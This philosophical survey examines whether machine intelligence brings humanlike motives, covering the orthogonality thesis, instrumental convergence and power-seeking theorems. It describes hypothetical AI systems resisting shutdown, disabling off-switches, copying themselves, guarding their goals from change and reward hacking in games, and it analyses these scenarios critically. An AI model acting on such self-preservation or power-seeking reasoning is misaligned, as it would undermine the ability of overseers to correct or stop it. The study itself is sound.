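### Why machines may not face the same problem

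Their explanations depend on conditions that may not hold for machines, such as repeated meetings. A program that someone runs for a single task and then deletes has no future meetings to protect, although a program that keeps permanent records could have far more of them than any human.

Comparable power matters too. Suppose one player is so strong that it gets 2.8 points, not 1, when neither side cooperates. Losing the other player's cooperation then hardly hurts it. Always cooperating beats always defecting for this player only if *w* is above 2/2.2, or about 0.91, so it needs an average of at least 11 rounds, while equal players need three. Trivers's swimmers also have to be equally vulnerable. A machine that its owners can restore from a backup has little reason to risk anything for a rescuer.

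Machines might also be able to verify each other's intentions without reading faces. Suppose two programs can inspect each other's code before a single round, and each follows the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Both get 3 points without needing guilt or gratitude, and neither programmer could gain by substituting a different program, because the other program would then defect. But this requires a guarantee that the inspected code is the code that will run, and inspection reveals much less about a large neural network.

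Two exact copies of a machine in exactly the same situation will make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives a copy a reason to cooperate, but human emotions did not evolve for this situation.

These differences separate Martians from machines, which McCarthy put together in one sentence. Martians with an evolutionary history would probably share some of the conditions that favour reciprocity, while machines might share few. Machines that deal with people over a long period would still face part of the cooperation problem, but they could solve it without human feelings. A player that cares only about its own points will cooperate with a reciprocator at *w* = 0.9, because cooperating earns it 30 points and defecting earns it 14. Frank's problem is harder to solve by calculation, since honest partners have to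 keep a promise even when they would gain by breaking it. A machine could do that if its builders gave it a rule it could not override, or made it want to keep its word.

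## Whether goals can be changed while intelligence stays the same

McCarthy assumed that people who build a machine can give it something like the human intellect and leave out whichever human motives they don't want. This works only if motives can be changed without changing the intellect. The evidence on this from the voles and foxes was mixed. For machines, philosophers have mostly argued about a claim called the orthogonality thesis.

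Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis and gave its standard form, that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means to something else. "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and final goals were the two axes of a graph, nearly every point would represent a possible agent. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

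This is close to McCarthy's view, except that Bostrom expects an evolved Martian, unlike a machine, to care about things like food, injury and offspring. He adds in a footnote that the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and that it may still be hard to give a very intelligent machine the goal its makers intend. McCarthy's claim requires more than logical possibility, because it is about what programmers would choose to put in.

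### Possible, buildable or likely

A year later Armstrong defended the thesis at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, after conceding that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less capable won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. His main claim is that, apart from such cases, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. He makes a weaker claim about the machines people could actually build, which is that high intelligence constrains their possible goals very little.

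Both claims are about which combinations are possible, not how often each will occur. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* objects that the name is confusing because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated" and so infer what is likely from what is possible. Armstrong himself expects the builders of the first such machines to aim for a narrow range of goals.

His argument for possibility starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns to maximise whatever reward signal it receives. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. Suppose an agent with AIXI's resources and some goal G set out to design a smaller, physically possible machine to pursue G. Anyone who denies the thesis for G has to hold that this designer would fail, and that a rich human society would also fail if it worked on the problem for a million years.

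Armstrong also gives more practical arguments, about machines that could be built. People threatened with a gun will put great effort into almost any task, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. A builder could reproduce this arrangement in one machine by combining a simple program that checks progress towards goal G with a clever one that wants to avoid punishment. Or the builder could start with an oracle, a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a particular action. A much less capable machine with goal G could ask the oracle about each available action and take the one that best achieves G. Together, the two would be a highly intelligent agent with goal G.

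The oracle argument depends on prediction being separable from wanting. Mathematically, it is.

### The rules of the world and the reward

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, set out the standard description of a decision problem. Its two main parts are the transition probabilities *P*, which govern where each action leads, and the reward function *R*. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. If the agent follows a policy π, let *P*_π be the table of its chances of moving from each state to each other state. The value of the policy is then

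*V* = *R* + γ*P*_π*R* + γ²*P*_π²*R* + … = (*I* − γ*P*_π)^(−1) *R*.

The first term is the reward now, the second is the expected reward one step later, and so on. The sum simplifies for the same reason that 1 + *x* + *x*² + … equals 1/(1 − *x*), with *I*, the table that leaves every state where it is, in place of the 1. The bracket depends on the world and on what the agent does. The reward *R* is outside the bracket, so a designer can replace it without changing *P*.

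Suppose an agent starts in the middle of three rooms, moves left or right, and then stays in the room it chose. Only the left room gives a reward, 1 point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going left gives nothing at the first step and 1 point at every later step, so it is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. Now suppose the reward is moved to the right room.

| Policy | Value when the left room pays | Value when the right room pays |
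|---|---|---|
| Go left | 9 | 0 |
| Go right | 0 | 9 |

An agent that knows where each move leads can earn 9 again as soon as it learns where the reward is, but an agent that has stored only the habit of going left, or only the number 9, has to start over. The formal separation therefore holds in an agent only if the agent has learned *P* in a form it can reuse.

The separation is also much clearer to a designer than to an observer. An observer who sees the agent go left can't tell whether it wants the left room and knows the way, or wants the right room and has confused the two. This is the difficulty Dennett saw in ascribing beliefs without desires.

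### What an agent has to relearn

The successor representation is a useful middle ground between full knowledge of *P* and a bare habit. For each state, the agent stores how much time it can expect to spend in every other state under its current policy, with later time discounted. This table is the term (*I* − γ*P*_π)^(−1) in the formula. When the reward changes, the agent can multiply the table by the new *R* to get the new values immediately, as *Reward Bases* points out. But these are the values of the old policy, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that the table alone doesn't straightforwardly give the new best policy.

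A corridor between the middle room and the right room can keep the agent from reaching the reward after it moves to the right room. An agent that has learned to go left everywhere has stored that, from the corridor, it would turn around and end up in the left room. Its table therefore gives the corridor a value of 0 when the reward moves, so the agent has no reason to enter, although walking through the corridor has a value of 8.1 from the starting point.

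In *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) tested agents that had to cross a 10 by 10 grid to a goal in one corner. Every 100 attempts, they moved the goal to another corner. An agent that learned the reward separately from a table of this kind took 34.5 steps on average, while one that stored only the values of its actions took 99.5. But the first agent still had to change its table each time the goal moved. In these runs, it began each new goal with almost random moves. When it made random moves 30 per cent of the time throughout instead, it learned the first goal but ran out of time on the next ones, until a goal like the first came up again.

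Whether an agent can take on a new goal also depends on what it ignores. *Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a grid in which moving right is always best. An agent that keeps only what this goal requires can treat every square as the same, but that summary is useless as soon as the best move depends on where the agent is. This complicates McCarthy's claim, because the theorems that show the most similarity between two successful minds assume minimal solutions, and an agent that is minimal for one goal has the least to carry over to another. Generalists adapt better to new goals, because competence at many long goals requires a fairly complete world model.

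Animals seem to have both reusable knowledge and fixed habits. In experiments that go back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, an animal explores a maze before there is any reward in it, and is later tested on whether it takes a good route to the food as soon as it knows where the food is. Animals sometimes adjust on the first trial after such a change, and sometimes carry on as before. Russek and colleagues also describe rats with damage to different parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Damage to one part stops rats from adjusting when a reward loses its value. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part still adjust, even after the long training that normally produces habits. However, these experiments change what a rat has reason to want at the moment, not its basic drives.

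### Goals decide which problems an agent meets

The formula holds *P* fixed while *R* varies, but a real agent learns mainly about the parts of the world that its goals take it to. Nayebi has a corollary that shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that an agent's tests fall into separate topics and that a share *p* of them concerns one topic. With average regret δ and a margin of 0.3, the share of that topic's tests that catch the agent confusing two situations that call for opposite bets is at most

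2δ / (0.75*p*).

With δ at 0.01, the limit is about 5 per cent if the topic makes up half the tests. If the topic makes up one test in 50, the formula gives 133 per cent, which is no limit. An agent can therefore do very well overall while knowing nothing about matters that its goals seldom involve.

The two halves of McCarthy's footnote are in tension. If problems shape the intellect and motives select the problems, then motives that vary freely should produce intellects that vary too. In 1971, McCarthy imagined a very intelligent being with a dog's motives. Satisfying those motives would hardly ever test its intelligence, so success at satisfying them can't explain why it is intelligent. Its intelligence must have come from a builder or from ancestors with harder lives.

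McCarthy could fairly reply that he claimed similar structures only for similar problems. Different ambitious goals may also lead to many of the same problems, because most require an agent to find resources and deal with rivals. If so, the objection is strongest for agents with narrow or easy goals.

Bennett (2021), in *Compression, The Fermi Paradox and Artificial Super-Intelligence*, takes the objection much further. He argues that an organism's body, surroundings and compulsions, such as hunger and pain, determine its task. People work out what someone means by asking what would make *them* behave that way, so two agents can communicate only if they have similar compulsions and experiences. Signals from a creature with other compulsions might look insane, or people might not notice them, because they ignore whatever has no bearing on their own needs. Bennett suggests that controlling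 a highly intelligent machine may require giving it humanlike compulsions and even limiting its intelligence.

He discusses this briefly as a possibility, without an experiment, and the strong version seems wrong. An observer can keep the same picture of the world and try out different rewards in it, as a chess player can recognise an opponent who is trying to lose. The zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that a honeybee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food, although he did not want to collect nectar. Still, people had kept bees for thousands of years before anyone decoded the dance, so Bennett may be right about attention.

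### Can a mind think without feelings?

Moss argues that thinking depends partly on motives. At any moment there are endless ways to divide up a scene and endless things to do next. A purely intellectual machine that tried to assess them all would never act, which is one version of what philosophers call the frame problem. In people, feelings narrow the options. A parent whose child drops food on the floor judges at once whether the child can still eat it, and Moss thinks a robot working from rules about cleanliness would struggle to do the same.

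His main example is Kismet, a robot whose designers gave it artificial disgust, meaning that it signalled rejection of unwanted things nearby. Moss replies that human disgust involves nausea and affects how people cook, store food and teach their children to wash. A robot built to clear up dung would need to be drawn to it. He thinks calling its inner state "disgust" would be arbitrary.

Moss also predicted that such machines would not pass any meaningful Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person. That prediction now looks wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes the answers of today's language models as virtually indistinguishable from those of a very knowledgeable human, even though the models have no stomachs. Moss could reply that the models learned the results of human disgust from people who wrote about food. But if so, a system can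 have the knowledge that a feeling produced without having the feeling, which supports McCarthy's claim unless a system that acquires the knowledge also acquires the motive.

Heylighen nevertheless agrees with Moss about the frame problem. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could go in about 4 × 10^88 ways, and there are 10^2000 possible 500-word replies from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could check them all against a goal. Organisms cope because evolution gave them many separate values, each of which rules out bad options early. Heylighen concludes that values and intelligence can't be separated in any mind that works in the real world, and that an agent devoted to one goal, such as making paperclips, couldn't cope with the number of possibilities.

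Chess is a poor example for Heylighen. AlphaZero copes with the same explosion although its only aim is to win, because it learned from its own games which moves deserve attention. What it learned does depend on that aim, since a version trained to lose would have to learn to look at other moves. So Heylighen is right that much of a working intellect consists of learned judgements about what matters, and that a designer can't swap the goal and keep those judgements. It doesn't follow that they have to serve humanlike goals, or many goals at once. He could answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and success there doesn't prove that a single simple goal could train a machine to cope with everything else.

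Heylighen also holds that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb values and knowledge together from human writing. Even if this is correct, it covers only one way of building a machine and leaves open what other methods, or further training, could produce.

### Where a trained network keeps its goals

If a machine has an explicit utility function, a formula that the rest of the program uses to score outcomes, a builder can replace it with another. Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true of such designs, but he accepts that neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't work that way. Builders have to choose a network's goals indirectly, through training.

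Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, thinks this is enough. In reinforcement learning, the trainers specify a reward function and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. The system can become excellent at this with almost any reward function, provided that rewards don't come too rarely. Programs that play video games, for example, often find a trick that earns points without playing the game properly, such as going round in circles forever. They are skilled at pursuing a pointless goal. Dung leaves open whether such a variety of rewards could also produce the ability to handle a wide range of real problems.

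His argument is weaker, though, where he assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal. If the left room in the three-room example is always blue and the right room always red, an agent that wants to be on the left and an agent that wants to be somewhere blue both earn 9. The rewards are the same for both goals, so they can't determine which one the system learns. The agents behave differently only when someone repaints the rooms. Although the designer chose the reward, the system's goal depends on chance or some quirk of the training method.

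*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a step towards networks with a separate place for goals. Its design learns about rewards and about the world in separate modules, so that a change in one means relearning only that module. This separation makes the system less efficient. *orthogonality is expensive* argues that a system able to serve any goal equally well would be far too inefficient, and that real designs give up some of that generality. The research on animals fits this, since working everything out afresh from *P* is more flexible than using stored values, but slower. A builder who never expects to change the goal has little reason to keep it separate.

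### Would a clever enough machine correct its goals?

Another objection is that intelligence and goals can't vary independently, because enough intelligence would lead any agent to better goals. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from human-like general intelligence, which can also reflect on goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for the first kind. But a person raised to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with more general intelligence than people couldn't do the same.

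Dung replies that an agent may be able to revise its goals but have no motive to. In the three-room example, an agent that wants the left reward can predict that it would go right if it came to want the right one. By its present standard, going right is worth 0 and keeping its goal is worth 9. People do change what they want, but Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. That explanation is incomplete, because people also give up religions and ambitions that they valued for their own sake. Bostrom allows for agents with final goals about their own goals, such as a wish to become more compassionate, and such an agent would have a reason to reconsider. So a machine might correct itself if its makers or its training had given it a wish of this kind.

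Olle Häggström has set out a more ambitious argument, which Dung also discusses, that a superintelligent machine would have to be moral. It has three assumptions: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent could know them, and nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without being motivated to do it. Philosophers call the first assumption moral realism and the third internalism. In a 2020 survey, 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics favoured realism and 41 per cent favoured internalism. The share who favour both could be as low as about 7 per cent, and Dung thinks that realists are less likely than others to be internalists.

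Even the full set of assumptions gives less protection than it appears to. Internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, an internalist would conclude that it had never really made the judgement, but this would not have prevented the killing. Bostrom makes a related point using philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

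Armstrong adds that people who wanted a machine to have bad goals, and suspected that intelligence would improve those goals, would do everything they could to prevent the improvement. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

Peter Railton's version of the objection is harder to dismiss because it concerns learning. He suggests that the capacities to respond to evidence and to what matters ethically may develop together, so that a machine that learned one would normally acquire the other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, whereas Dung mentions psychopaths as possible examples of people who understand morality perfectly well but don't care about it. Both could be right about different psychopaths. But in humans the two capacities develop in the same evolved brain and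 the same kind of childhood, so even a strong link between them in people might not hold in a machine.

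## Motives and emotions that problem solving may itself require

Some motives may come from problem solving itself rather than from accidents of evolution or a builder's choices. An agent that plans will want whatever its plans require, and some things help with so many plans that agents with very different final goals would all want them. To that extent, McCarthy's argument about intellect would also apply to motivation, because the problem would determine what the agent wants.

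### Goals that serve other goals

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His opening example is a robot built only to play chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would not need fear or greed to do this. Being turned off would stop it from winning games, and more computing power would probably help it win more. It would also protect its goal from change, because it would stop winning at chess if it came to prefer another game.

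Bostrom gave the argument a more careful form in 2012, in the paper that named the orthogonality thesis. He called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He listed survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals are visible to others may benefit from changing them so that the others will trust it.

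Dennett had a reason to suppose that evolved aliens would not normally desire their own destruction, but it did not apply to a newly built machine. Omohundro and Bostrom give a reason that does, which is that survival is useful to a machine that plans, even if the machine did not evolve.

But the two reasons lead to different wants. Natural selection left people with a fear of death that persists even when staying alive no longer serves their plans. An instrumental want should disappear when it stops being useful. AlphaZero, for example, values its queen above every other piece except the king, but sacrifices it when doing so wins the game. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, recommends predicting a powerful AI's behavior as one would predict a chess program's, by asking what it would have to do to succeed.

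The right strength for an instrumental want depends on the situation. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee, and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It could disable its switch first, but the delay would add a 5 per cent chance that the coffee runs out, so it does better to leave the switch alone. If it has a hundred such errands, however, the chance that nobody ever switches it off falls to about 37 per cent, while the delay occurs only once. An agent therefore has much more reason to protect itself when its project is long.

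### Counting reward functions

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to state A, and the right path leads to a hall with three doors, to states B, C and D. Once the agent enters any of these four states, it stays there for good. A might stand for being switched off, and the others for three things the agent could do if it stayed on.

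Suppose that each of the four states is worth either 0 or 1 to the agent. That gives 2^4 = 16 possible reward functions:

| Reward function | How many | Best path |
|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1, the others 0 | 1 | Left |
| A is worth 0, at least one of the others 1 | 7 | Right |
| A is worth 1, at least one of the others 1 | 7 | Either |
| All four are worth 0 | 1 | Either |

Of the eight reward functions that favour one path, seven favour the path with more options. The result is similar if the four states have four different values. There are 24 ways to assign the values, and A has the highest value in only 6 of them.

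The theorem generalises this second count. It applies when one branch contains a copy of everything the other branch offers, and more. For any reward function, the larger branch is optimal under at least half of the possible rearrangements of its values among the states, provided the agent is patient enough. Turner and colleagues define the power of a position, roughly, as how well an agent could do from there on average over many reward functions. If each state's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the left path yields ½ on average and the hall yields ¾, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

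The condition about patience matters because the agent in the example loses a step by going through the hall. If the discount factor is γ and the hall gives no reward, going right is best for a share 0.75γ of the random reward functions. This share is 74 per cent when γ is 0.99, but only 37.5 per cent when γ is 0.5. An agent that cares mainly about the next moment would therefore usually go left and let itself be switched off.

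### What the critics leave standing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a highly intelligent agent with randomly selected desires and asked which choices those desires would tend to favour. He found three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that give more options later. He found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

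The fork helps to show why an agent might not favour survival. The world carries on after an agent is switched off, and the agent may care which of many outcomes follows. Suppose being switched off, the left path, can lead to five outcomes and staying on, the right path, to three, each with a random value. If the agent can decide what happens after it is switched off, say by leaving instructions, the best of the eight outcomes lies on the left five times in eight. But if chance decides, the agent can expect only the average of the five on the left, and the right path is better for 85 per cent of reward functions. The bias is therefore towards having a choice, and survival matters only because agents rarely have a choice about what happens after they are switched off. An agent that could stay on only in a locked cell, with nothing to decide, would not have this reason to stay on.

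The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the leading theorems do little to support the fear that AI systems will take power from humanity. An agent that takes the path with three doors seeks power in Turner's sense, but it harms nobody. Showing that an agent would overpower people to get more doors requires a further argument, because people resist and a failed attempt could leave the agent worse off.

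The theorem also counts reward functions as if every arrangement of values were equally likely, but builders don't choose goals at random. A builder who wants a machine to accept being switched off will aim for one of the 6 arrangements, out of 24, that make A best. The builder may miss, because the reward used in training doesn't determine the goals a network acquires, but there is no reason to think the misses would be random. The theorem is also limited to optimal policies, which real machines at best approximate. In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many non-optimal decision rules, though their version still relies on counting rearrangements.

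An agent that plans far ahead in a world it can affect has *some* reason, for most goals it might have, to keep its options open and its goals unchanged. This would be true of a Martian as well as a machine. Such a reason is much weaker than a drive, because the disadvantages of acting on it may outweigh the advantages, and a well-chosen final goal may remove it altogether.

It also makes it harder to separate intellect from motive as McCarthy does. Working out that a plan needs electricity is problem solving, and in 1971 he had already described programs that generate subgoals from their goals. One could call this convergence in motive, or convergence in an intellectual skill, with the want for electricity as just its output. In either case, McCarthy's phrase about what "we would not be inclined to program" doesn't apply, since nobody needs to program a want that the machine can work out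 for itself.

### Simon's interrupts

A system's motivational structure includes both what it wants, such as its instrumental goals, and how those wants compete to control its behavior. Some researchers have argued that any intelligent agent needs something like emotion to manage this competition.

In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that human thought is bound up with feelings and serves many motives at once, while computer programs seemed to have one goal and no feelings. Herbert Simon, who helped create the General Problem Solver, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), where he tried to show that a familiar kind of machine could meet both objections. He began by assuming that people attend to very little at a time. In a tenth of a second, about as long as the simplest reflex takes, the brain works on only about seven familiar items.

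Such a system can serve many goals without emotion by putting them in a queue and starting each one when the last has finished. It needs rules for when to stop working on a goal, and Simon listed four. It can stop when it has achieved the goal, done well enough, run out of time, or run out of methods to try. He called the last two impatience and discouragement, though they are only rules for ending a routine. A single goal can also carry many conditions. For example, a gentleman who wants dinner also wants to be properly dressed, to eat with a knife and fork, and to have obtained the beef legally.

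Queuing works if the system's needs take up little of its time and each one arises early enough to wait its turn. Suppose a warehouse robot has 90 minutes of jobs waiting when it detects that its battery will last only another 30. In a strict queue, recharging comes last, so the robot runs out of power before it can recharge. Its designers can fix this by making it detect the need two hours ahead, but they can't give it that much warning of a shelf about to fall on it.

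Simon concluded that a system with urgent needs must be interruptible. Some part of it has to monitor for problems while the rest works, and be able to suspend the current task. He called this mechanism emotion and identified three sources of interruption in people: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as thirst, and memories that cause anxiety.

The theory explains some facts about human emotion quite well. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice, he learns a single routine that covers talking and balancing, so he breaks off less often and feels less alarm. Other people are the least predictable part of most people's surroundings, which would explain why dealing with them is so emotional, and why an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful than a beginner does. Emotion can also do harm on this account,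 because an intense alarm that doesn't stop keeps interrupting the response it triggered.

However, ordinary computers have interrupts. When someone presses a key or the power begins to fail, the processor pauses its current program, deals with the event and then resumes. Few people would say that a laptop with a failing battery is afraid. Simon could reply that the laptop has no goals of its own for the event to threaten, but that would mean interruption alone is not enough for emotion. He limited his claim by setting aside bodily arousal and feelings, which he took to be effects of the interruption, and he doubted that the theory covered the emotion people feel when listening to music.

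His argument also depends on how fast the system is compared with its surroundings. A machine that reviewed all its goals every thousandth of a second would do so a hundred times during one human reflex. It could deal with a falling shelf at its next review and might hardly need a separate interrupt. But some events are faster than any review, and reviewing many goals thoroughly takes time, so a faster machine needs interrupts less but still needs them.

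### Why Sloman and Croucher expected emotional robots

In *Why robots will have emotions* (1981), the philosopher Aaron Sloman and his colleague Monica Croucher drew a bolder conclusion from similar premises. They treated emotions as processes that arise when motives, beliefs and perceptions interact, and argued that understanding emotions requires studying the architecture of the whole mind.

In *A proposal for a study of motive processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) describe an architecture with more parts than Simon's. Motives are the system's current wants. Motive generators are mechanisms that produce new wants under certain conditions, as a parent's brain produces a wish to help when a child cries. They also mention motive comparators, a term they credit to Sloman (1987), which choose between wants. They stress that people have many independent motives, so no single top-level goal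 can explain everything a person does.

Imagine a hospital robot with this design:

1. It is carrying medicine to a patient and planning its route.
2. It hears a crash. One of its generators responds to signs of injury by producing a new motive, to go and help.
3. Something has to decide whether the new motive deserves attention. A careful decision would use up the attention that the robot needs for its route, so the check has to be quick and rough.
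4. The motive gets through, and the robot stops planning. It works out that a nurse is closer and that the medicine is urgent, so it carries on.
5. Someone cries out, the generator produces the motive again, and the robot loses its place again.

Sloman developed the third step in the same 1987 paper by distinguishing a motive's insistence, which is its power to get past the check, from its importance. A system that could measure importance instantly would not need insistence. Without that ability, a system will sometimes let unimportant motives through and block important ones.

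Sloman and Croucher describe emotion in terms of disturbances in which one motive, or the triggering of a generator, disrupts the processes that other motives have started. Merely imagining that a motive is fulfilled or violated can have the same effect, so their description would cover worry and daydreaming as well as alarm.

In Sloman and Croucher's account, emotions arise without anyone building them in. When a participant in an online discussion suggested that emotions might emerge from the behaviours a system needs to survive in the real world, Sloman (1990) replied that he and Croucher had argued to this effect. This does not mean that intelligence needs emotions, and Sloman later criticised researchers who inferred that it does. Emotions could be a side effect, like the heat in a car's brakes. The brakes get hot because they work by friction. The heat does not help to stop the car,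 but it is hard to build friction brakes that stay cold.

The argument's weak point is that it uses the word "emotion" so broadly. A computer that receives too many interrupts can spend all its time responding to them and get no work done. One process is then disturbed by others, rather like Simon's alarm that never stops, but hardly anyone would call the computer distraught. The word "emotion" seems more natural when the motives involved are described more richly, but then the resemblance to human emotion comes from the motives as well as the architecture.

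### When the right bet depends on the season

Neither Simon's design argument nor Sloman and Croucher's includes a proof. Nayebi's Corollary 4 is a theorem about a related need in an agent that operates under several regimes, such as a safe season and a dangerous one, and cannot tell from its latest observation which regime it is in.

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass and must bet on whether a predator will appear if it stays. A predator appears 90 per cent of the time in the dry season and 10 per cent in the wet season, but the rustle sounds the same in both. An animal whose memory doesn't register the season has to bet the same way all year. If it always bets that the rustle is harmless, it does as well as possible in the wet season, so its regret is 0. In the dry season it wins 10 per cent of its bets when it could have won 90 per cent, so its regret, the share of possible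 wins it misses, is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Its average regret over the two seasons is about 0.44.

The corollary states this generally. Let *c* be 4γ/(1 + 2γ), the regret from always making the worse bet when the margin is γ. Consider the tests in which the agent's memory is in the same state under two regimes that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least γ. Their share of all the tests is at most

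2 × average regret / *c*.

As average regret falls towards zero, this share does too. An agent that does nearly as well as possible must therefore remember which regime it is in whenever the regime reverses a confident bet.

Nayebi suggests that in agents with bodies, such variables are analogous to what neuroscientists call affective or homeostatic modulators, which influence attention, learning and choice across many tasks. The nearest everyday equivalent is perhaps a mood. An anxious person notices threats of every kind more quickly, which would be useful if the world had actually become more dangerous.

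The animal's memory could behave much like a mood. Suppose it starts out thinking the two seasons equally likely. One predator raises its estimate of the probability of the dry season to 90 per cent. A harmless rustle brings it back to 50, and a second lowers it to 10. The animal becomes wary after a fright and calms down after harmless rustles, but it is only updating a probability, which a pocket calculator could do.

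The corollary is a special case of Nayebi's memory theorem, so its proof would also work for a robot that has to remember which of two corridors it is in. It doesn't require the regime to be good or bad for the agent, or a single variable that affects everything. An agent could store separate information about rustles, shadows and smells and satisfy the theorem without anything like a general mood. A designer might well prefer one shared variable because it takes less memory, but that is an argument from efficiency, like Minsky's.

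The requirement also does not apply where the regime rarely matters, as with topics that seldom come up in an agent's tests. Nayebi says that his claim concerns functional organisation and does not commit him to any theory of emotion or subjective experience. The corollary gives no reason to expect a machine to feel anxious, and it does not single out anxiety, grief or any other human emotion.

### McCarthy's reply to Sloman and Croucher

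McCarthy answered Sloman and Croucher directly in the 1990s. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he argues that a robot will need to know a lot about its own mind to do the tasks people give it. For example, it must often be able to conclude that it can't answer a question from memory and has to look elsewhere. If someone asks whether a friend is at home, the robot has to see that everything it knows fits both answers, so thinking harder won't help. McCarthy proposed formalising this with a method of Gödel's for showing that a statement is consistent with a theory.

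Sloman agrees that a robot could benefit from self-knowledge, and his *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) cites McCarthy's paper and his own earlier work for the reasons. He adds that a robot can notice that something more important than its current task has come up only if it can carry on with the task, monitor how it is going and compare it with the alternative, all at the same time.

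They disagree about emotions. McCarthy gave his reasons in a section headed "Robots Should Not be Equipped with Human-like Emotions", which the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reproduces. He accepts that one could build a robot with human-like emotions, but says it would take a special effort, separate from making the robot intelligent.

His argument assumes that people reason mainly with the few ideas they are conscious of. Much of this reasoning is nonmonotonic, which means that a new fact can overturn a conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that it can fly, but withdraws this conclusion on remembering that Tweety is a penguin. So what people conclude depends on which ideas they are conscious of at the time.

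McCarthy thought that emotions work by changing which ideas enter the mind. Anger brings up thoughts about its target and ways to attack it. Hormones, which he compared to the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, open gates that admit whole classes of ideas at once. In his example, a paranoid man may stop believing that the CIA is controlling him by radio when he takes his medicine, and believe it again when he goes off it. His blood chemistry can't contain such a complicated theory, but it can bring up ideas about threats that are stored in his brain.

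McCarthy thought this design suited simple animals and that humans inherited it from them. He did not want it in robots, because it brings ideas into consciousness in an uncontrolled way. If a robot has to act against people who seem dangerous, its designers should make that one of its goals and rank it with the others. People already advise each other to respond rationally to danger and insult, and call it "panic" when they don't. A programmer could build panic into a robot by storing a number for its level of fear and letting that number influence which sentences enter short-term memory. McCarthy thought panic would not come automatically with human-level intelligence.

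McCarthy also objected to another human trait that bears on instrumental goals. Children learn ideas of good and bad in order to please their parents, and these ideas can later become independent of that wish. He wrote that robots should not let subgoals come to dominate the larger goals they serve. His concern was subgoals that persist after they stop being useful, whereas Omohundro worried that machines would pursue useful subgoals too effectively. A machine's desire to stay on would not be an accidental feature while the machine had coffee to fetch, but it would become one if it persisted when there was no more coffee to fetch.

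McCarthy's last reason was that human society was already complicated enough. If robots were visibly sad, bored or angry, people, starting with children, would respond to them as persons, and robots would probably come to occupy some place in that society.

### What they disagree about

The two sides agree about a good deal if one sets aside the word "emotion". Both accept that a robot will have several goals, must monitor itself, and must sometimes drop one task for another. McCarthy describes a fear variable that would do what Simon wanted an interrupt to do. Neither side's arguments require the robot to feel anything. In the revised abstract of his paper, McCarthy remarks that if the advocates of qualia (the felt qualities of experience) are right, robots apparently won't need qualia to behave as humans do.

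They disagree about how far a designer can control interruptions. McCarthy's advice to rank urgent reactions with the robot's other goals assumes that there is time to rank them, and Simon argued that sometimes there isn't. The quick check in Sloman's account will also make mistakes. Suppose that one event in 100 is an emergency, and that the check lets through 95 per cent of emergencies and 5 per cent of everything else. Out of 10,000 events, it lets through 95 of the 100 emergencies and 495 of the 9,900 others. About five interruptions in six are therefore false alarms, although the check is right 95 per cent of the time. A stricter check would miss more emergencies.

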